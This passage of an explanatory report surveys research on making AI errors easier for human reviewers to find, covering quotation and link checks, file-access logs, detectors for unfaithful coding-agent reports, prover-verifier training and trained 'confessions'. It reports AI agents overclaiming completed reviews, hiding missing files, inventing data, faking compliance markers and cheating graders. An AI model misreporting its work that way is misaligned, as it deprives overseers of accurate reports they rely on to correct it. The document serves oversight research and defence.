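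The comparison favours hiding, though, because human annotators had already identified the false facts, so Do and Geyer could remove every error and nothing else. A real system would also delete some true facts, and readers find omissions hard to notice, as with the AI scribes. The "[..]" at least shows where something is missing, whereas an editor who sees a vague sentence has no reason to ask what the model originally wrote.

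### Would users prefer a rival that sounds sure?

A company may worry that if its model admits doubt, customers will switch to one that doesn't. The experiment by Kim and colleagues provides some evidence for this. First-person doubt helped people most, but it also lowered their wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called the AI "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it.

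Abstaining can also make some people less willing to accept an AI's later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people who saw themselves as having little expertise accepted less advice if the AI had previously abstained, while people who considered themselves experts accepted more.

Experts may welcome a model's doubt because they can act on it. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2, and each review took about 39 seconds instead of 45. Higher trust and faster reviews are improvements only if the physicians still caught the AI's errors, which ratings and review times don't measure.

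An institution has less reason than a casual user to prefer the assured model, because it can test both models on past cases with known answers. If it relies on staff satisfaction surveys instead, it may well choose the model that hedges less. That advantage may not last, since people in the betting experiment bet less on an AI's answers after it had been confidently wrong.

### How many warnings are too many?

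Readers also start to ignore warnings that appear too often, as hospital staff do with false alarms. One programmer recalled seeing low-probability code highlighted every two or three lines and said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Showing fewer warnings helps only if the remaining ones are in the right places.

A good track record can also lead people to overlook a warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers were right, but that the accuracy people had seen had a stronger effect on whether they accepted the answers. Staff who have mostly seen the varied model answer correctly may therefore accept an answer marked 35% without checking it.

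Staff can also overreact to a warning. The varied model's low confidence figures help the pensions office if staff treat them as a reason to check, but staff who rejected all 100 low-confidence answers without checking would throw away 35 correct ones.

The number of warnings should also depend on the stakes. Suppose a check costs 3 units and finds any error, a repair costs 1, a missed error costs 20, and staff find errors only by checking. With the steady model, each check saves a net 0.8 units on average, so the office should check all 400 answers, for a total of 1,280 units including repairs. With the varied model, it should check only the 100 low-confidence answers. Checking and repairing those costs 365 units, and the 15 errors missed among the rest cost 300, for a total of 665.

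A developer doesn't know what errors cost each customer, so it can't choose the right threshold for all of them. It can supply a confidence figure and let each office decide when to show a warning, and some of the programmers asked for that kind of control. If a missed error cost the pensions office 100 units, even answers with 95% confidence would be worth checking, and the varied model would no longer save the office any work.

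## How can a model's work be built so that its errors are easy to find?

When a missed error would do so much harm that an office has to check every answer, the office can save time only by making each check faster. Suppose a clerk at the pensions office needs twenty minutes to find the rule behind a model's answer. If the answer comes with the relevant sentence from the rulebook and a link to the page, the same check might take one minute. A wrong answer would read just as well as before, but its error would be more legible, meaning easier for the clerk to find. Developers can make errors more legible by changing what the model delivers, the software around it, or its training.

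### Quotations and links

Software can check an exact quotation by searching the source for the quoted words, which takes almost no computation. This search would expose an invented quotation like the one Deloitte's report attributed to a federal judge. Anthropic's Citations feature records which characters of a document a passage came from, so a reviewer can see the claim beside the source's words.

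It would also expose a less obvious error that *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes. Models sometimes wrote "The passage states" before a premise that appeared only in the question.

A match shows only that the words exist in the place the software searched. A program that searched the whole web for the *Schoolyard Games* citation would have found a match in the university style guide. Even when the match is in the right source, a person or another program has to judge whether the words support the claim. For example, the next sentence in the rulebook might exclude the pensioner the clerk is writing to.

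Most research tools provide links instead of quotations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The systems probably invented most of these, although the archive doesn't hold every page.

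Rao and colleagues then let three models use a link checker to correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because websites blocked it. A smaller model called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already rejected.

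A working link is much weaker evidence than a source that supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports. Their software paired each claim with its citation, and an AI judge compared the claim with the cited page. These are five of the results:

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
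|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

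The true figures may be somewhat better, because the judge counted a claim as unsupported whenever the judge was unsure, and the software assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it. Newer models may also do better. But a link checker can't close a gap this large, because it removes the errors a reader would find with one click and leaves those that take careful reading to find.

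Citations can also be accurate but incomplete, so *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures both accuracy and thoroughness. In its example, four of an answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The answer could have made ten accurate citations from its sources, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A developer who measured only accuracy could improve the score by citing less. The number of citations isn't a better measure. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Google's research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than its rivals, but Perplexity's had a higher share of accurate citations.

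### Which files did the model read?

Quotations come from the documents a model used, so a reader can't tell from them whether it ignored others. A manager who asks for a review of 50 contracts also needs to know whether the model opened all 50.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code. The researchers compared each final report with a record of the files the model had opened. A file counted as opened if the model had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

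In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the model left at least one file unopened. It disclosed the gap in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Models missed 58% of the defects when they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32% when they had opened every file. They missed 77% when they disclosed a gap, but the reader knew that the review was unfinished.

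These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably produce false claims.

Keeping a record of what a model read takes little effort, because the software that hands files to the model can write it. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant whose software logs every action. Each entry lists the files the assistant read or changed, along with a fingerprint, a short code that changes if a file's contents do. If the model only asserts a connection between two items, the software labels the connection "declared" and never upgrades that label. A reviewer can therefore distinguish what the software observed from what the model claimed.

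A model can open a file without reading much of it. In 18% of the runs that opened every file, the model had seen less than half of the lines. The essay published by Hetzscholdt points out that a file may also reach the model blank, for example when someone uploads a scan with no readable text. The record should therefore show how much text reached the model, not just the file's name.

### Logs and test results

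If an AI agent's file edits, program runs and tests are logged, an overseer can check its final report against what happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the logs and found that 162 of them (37%) made at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support.

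The false claims often came with real evidence. One agent ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but it had sent its work to the wrong branch (a separate version of the code). Another reported "All clean" because a checking program had printed "No fixes applied". That line showed that the program had finished, but not whether it had found errors. A manager who looked for passed tests would have accepted both reports.

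Logs are long, and few managers can interpret them. Yang and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log. It found 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When the researchers just asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its warnings were correct. The researchers also propose that reports state the conditions of each test. One agent started a plug-in using only a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it would start normally. It should have added that nobody had yet tried the plug-in in the real program.

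A reviewer may need to check the facts in a report even when its conclusion is right. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes one experiment in which all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts and another 11 went beyond what the model had permission to conclude.

An overseer with little time should probably check reports of success first. In one part of *AgentSWE* (2026), nine reports were inconsistent with the log, and all nine were reports of completed work. The 21 reports of failure or partial completion were all consistent with the log, though these numbers are small.

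Automatic checks mostly catch failures that someone has thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of failures in one working agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of failure, though they stopped 87% from recurring. The best way to detect failures was for a person to read the output.

### Stopping when something is missing

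*TrustDABench* (2026) describes a model that had to count the entries that two personnel lists shared. One of the files was missing, but the model answered "0". A manager would take that to mean that there was no overlap. The model should have stopped and named the missing file.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on 200 tasks with broken tools, missing files or files that lacked the answer. When a model could not open a file, it hid the problem 62.5% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for a file that did not exist online, models in 45% of cases invented one and saved it without any sign that it was made up.

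Strict answer formats led to more hidden failures, as they did for GPT-5.2 and the missing charts. Removing them lowered the rate of hidden failures from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, one of three models in a follow-up test. When the three models were told to report problems and not to guess, the share of failures they hid fell from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%.

Ordinary software can check that every input exists before the model starts to write. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined 1,275 tables of flights that an agent had produced. In 25 of them, the agent garbled some real flights. In another five, it invented flights, and in all five the results the user had asked for had never reached the model. In a test conversation where the results were also missing, a different design showed no flights. A traveller would notice an empty table but might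 try to book an invented flight.

The software can stop only if it detects that something has gone wrong. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for people with the job title "vp" and got 28,417 results. A search for "vice_president" returned none, with no error message, because the database didn't use that term. When they entered a company size in the wrong format, the database ignored it and returned 160,884 people from companies of any size.

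They then sent deliberately faulty requests to services from 27 companies. If the rule for valid requests was in a form that software could check, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. If the rule was only in a written description, the request failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. AI models noticed only 12% of the silent failures, and in 41% they told the user that no results existed. The models used wrong terms in all 88 attempts without a machine-readable list of accepted terms, and in none of 89 attempts with one. Several of the researchers work for Monid, the company whose platform they used, but they published a record of every request.

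An error message leaves the work undone, and staff may switch off a check that stops them too often. AI coding tools can also undermine this safeguard. According to *AIRA* (2026), the code they write tends to suppress errors and keep running, because a crash looks worse than a poor result.

A check for missing inputs won't catch a false input. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, a model correctly responded that it could not work out a seller's income without a price. When the question included an invented price of $3, the model used it without comment and answered $42.

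### Checking one claim at a time

A reviewer can rarely mark a long report as just right or wrong. If software splits the report into separate claims, reviewers can divide the work and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. They can also start with the claims that would do the most harm if false. Checking time grows with the number of claims, and at one minute each, a report with 400 claims takes almost seven hours to check.

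A list of claims contains only what the model wrote, so every item can be true while the report leaves out something vital. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found this problem with AI judges of medical notes. A panel reviewed the errors the judges suspected and upheld 32% of the wrong doses and 25% of the inventions, but only 6% of the omissions. A judge can't point to an omission in the note the way it can point to a wrong dose.

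Reviewers can find more omissions by starting from a list of what the document should contain. If a medical note must have an entry for allergies, a blank entry is easy to see. The list only helps with omissions that its writers expected.

### Training a model to write for a checker

Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model to solve grade-school math problems correctly. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

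The researchers then trained two models against each other. The "prover" wrote solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" learned to predict which were correct. They rewarded the prover for correct, convincing solutions in half of the cases (its "helpful" role) and for wrong, convincing ones in the other half (its "sneaky" role). They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solutions and repeated the process.

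*V* is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If *V* was positive, the prover's reward was *V* for a solution that suited its role and −*V* for one that did not. If *V* was zero or negative, the reward was −1. A helpful prover therefore received a positive reward for a correct solution only if the verifier scored it above average.

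The verifier was meant to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject any wrong solution that a similar model could write (soundness). Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge, although people had taken no part in the training.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model could avoid it by solving the problem first and then writing a separate, checkable proof. The method also needed known answers, which a ten-year education plan doesn't have. The method worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover or 10,000 times smaller.

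### Training a model to report its own failures

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a different approach, in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking could write a report, called a "confession", after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate program rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure did not reduce the reward for the answer.

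*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might get more reward for an honest confession than for a false one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Cheating then gets more reward on average. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but a model that cheated can show how it did so. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, the honest confession gets more reward.

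In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, then admitted in its confession that it had failed. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. Taken literally, that is a share of all answers, not just those that broke instructions, so if the model had broken instructions in a fifth of its answers, it would have left 22% of those failures unconfessed.

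Confessions are less useful for errors the model has not detected. OpenAI found that almost all the failures that confessions missed came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not recognised. A model could therefore confess to skipping a check but not to inventing a film, if it had no sign that the film was invented. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly when its overseers ask about a problem but not mention problems they never thought of.

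A comment on the forum LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, also objects that an overseer can easily verify an admission that comes with evidence, but a confession that nothing went wrong is as hard to verify as the original answer. An overseer should therefore treat a clean confession as much weaker evidence of success than an admission is of failure.

When training doesn't reward admitting failure, how often a model does so can also vary between training runs. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles made the rates more consistent, though it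 also reduced the small models' accuracy. An institution should therefore retest how often a model admits failure after each update, even if the new version is just as accurate.

Training on one kind of honesty may not carry over to another. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had rewarded an earlier model for admitting that it could not do impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were given a review task that was possible but tedious, and when they left a review incomplete, they still hid or denied it 94% of the time. That figure comes from ordinary reports, so it doesn't show how well confessions would have worked.

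### Can evidence add polish?

Quotations, logs and confessions may make an answer more convincing even to readers who don't check them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) studied people who worked with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, and only made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

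This seems to conflict with the prover-verifier experiment, in which clearer solutions helped people judge more accurately. One likely reason for the difference is that a reader can check each step of a school mathematics problem without other information, while an explanation of why a model chose an answer may contain nothing the reader can test. Evidence is more likely to help if a reader can compare it with something the model did not write, such as the rulebook or a log kept by other software.

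Readers also have to make the comparison. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested "cognitive forcing", which includes making people reach their own decision before they see the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most from it. However, people tended to prefer and trust the designs that helped them less.

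Deciding first also means doing some of the work twice, so an institution might require it only for important cases and a random sample of the rest. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, recommends brief interruptions, such as a prompt that presents an alternative view. That would take less work, but her article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the idea.

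### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

An institution can test whether any of these designs help by planting errors, as researchers did to test the error-checking program Orthrus. Airport security does this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. If reviewers at the pensions office catch 12 of 40 planted errors, the detection rate *d* is about 30%. With only 40 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%.

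The office can then estimate how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers found 6 real errors in those documents, there were probably about 20 in total (6/0.3), so about 14 are still there.

This works only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Suppose 20 of the planted errors are invented references and the other 20 are genuine references that don't support the claim. If reviewers catch 10 of the first kind and 2 of the second, the overall rate is still 30%. But if nine in ten of the model's real errors are of the second kind, reviewers will catch only about 14% of its real errors. The office should therefore base its planted errors on real ones it has already found, though those may be the easier ones to find. A model like the sneaky prover might supply subtler errors.

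Smyth and colleagues checked each planted defect before using it. A model given only the relevant files had to report the defect, and stop reporting it once the researchers removed it. This confirmed that the defects were real and could be found, but not that they resembled the errors people make at work.

Planting too many errors can also distort the result, because people catch more errors when errors are common. If the office plants one error in every 100 documents, it will need 4,000 documents to plant 40. It also has to list the planted errors beforehand and remove them all before anyone acts on the documents.

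The office can use the same method to compare designs. It could give one group of reviewers reports with quotations and links, and another group the same reports without them. If the first group caught 14 of 40 planted errors and the second caught 12, the office would have little reason to think the additions helped, because the difference could easily be chance. If the first group caught 30 and the second still caught 12, the quotations and links would be worth including.
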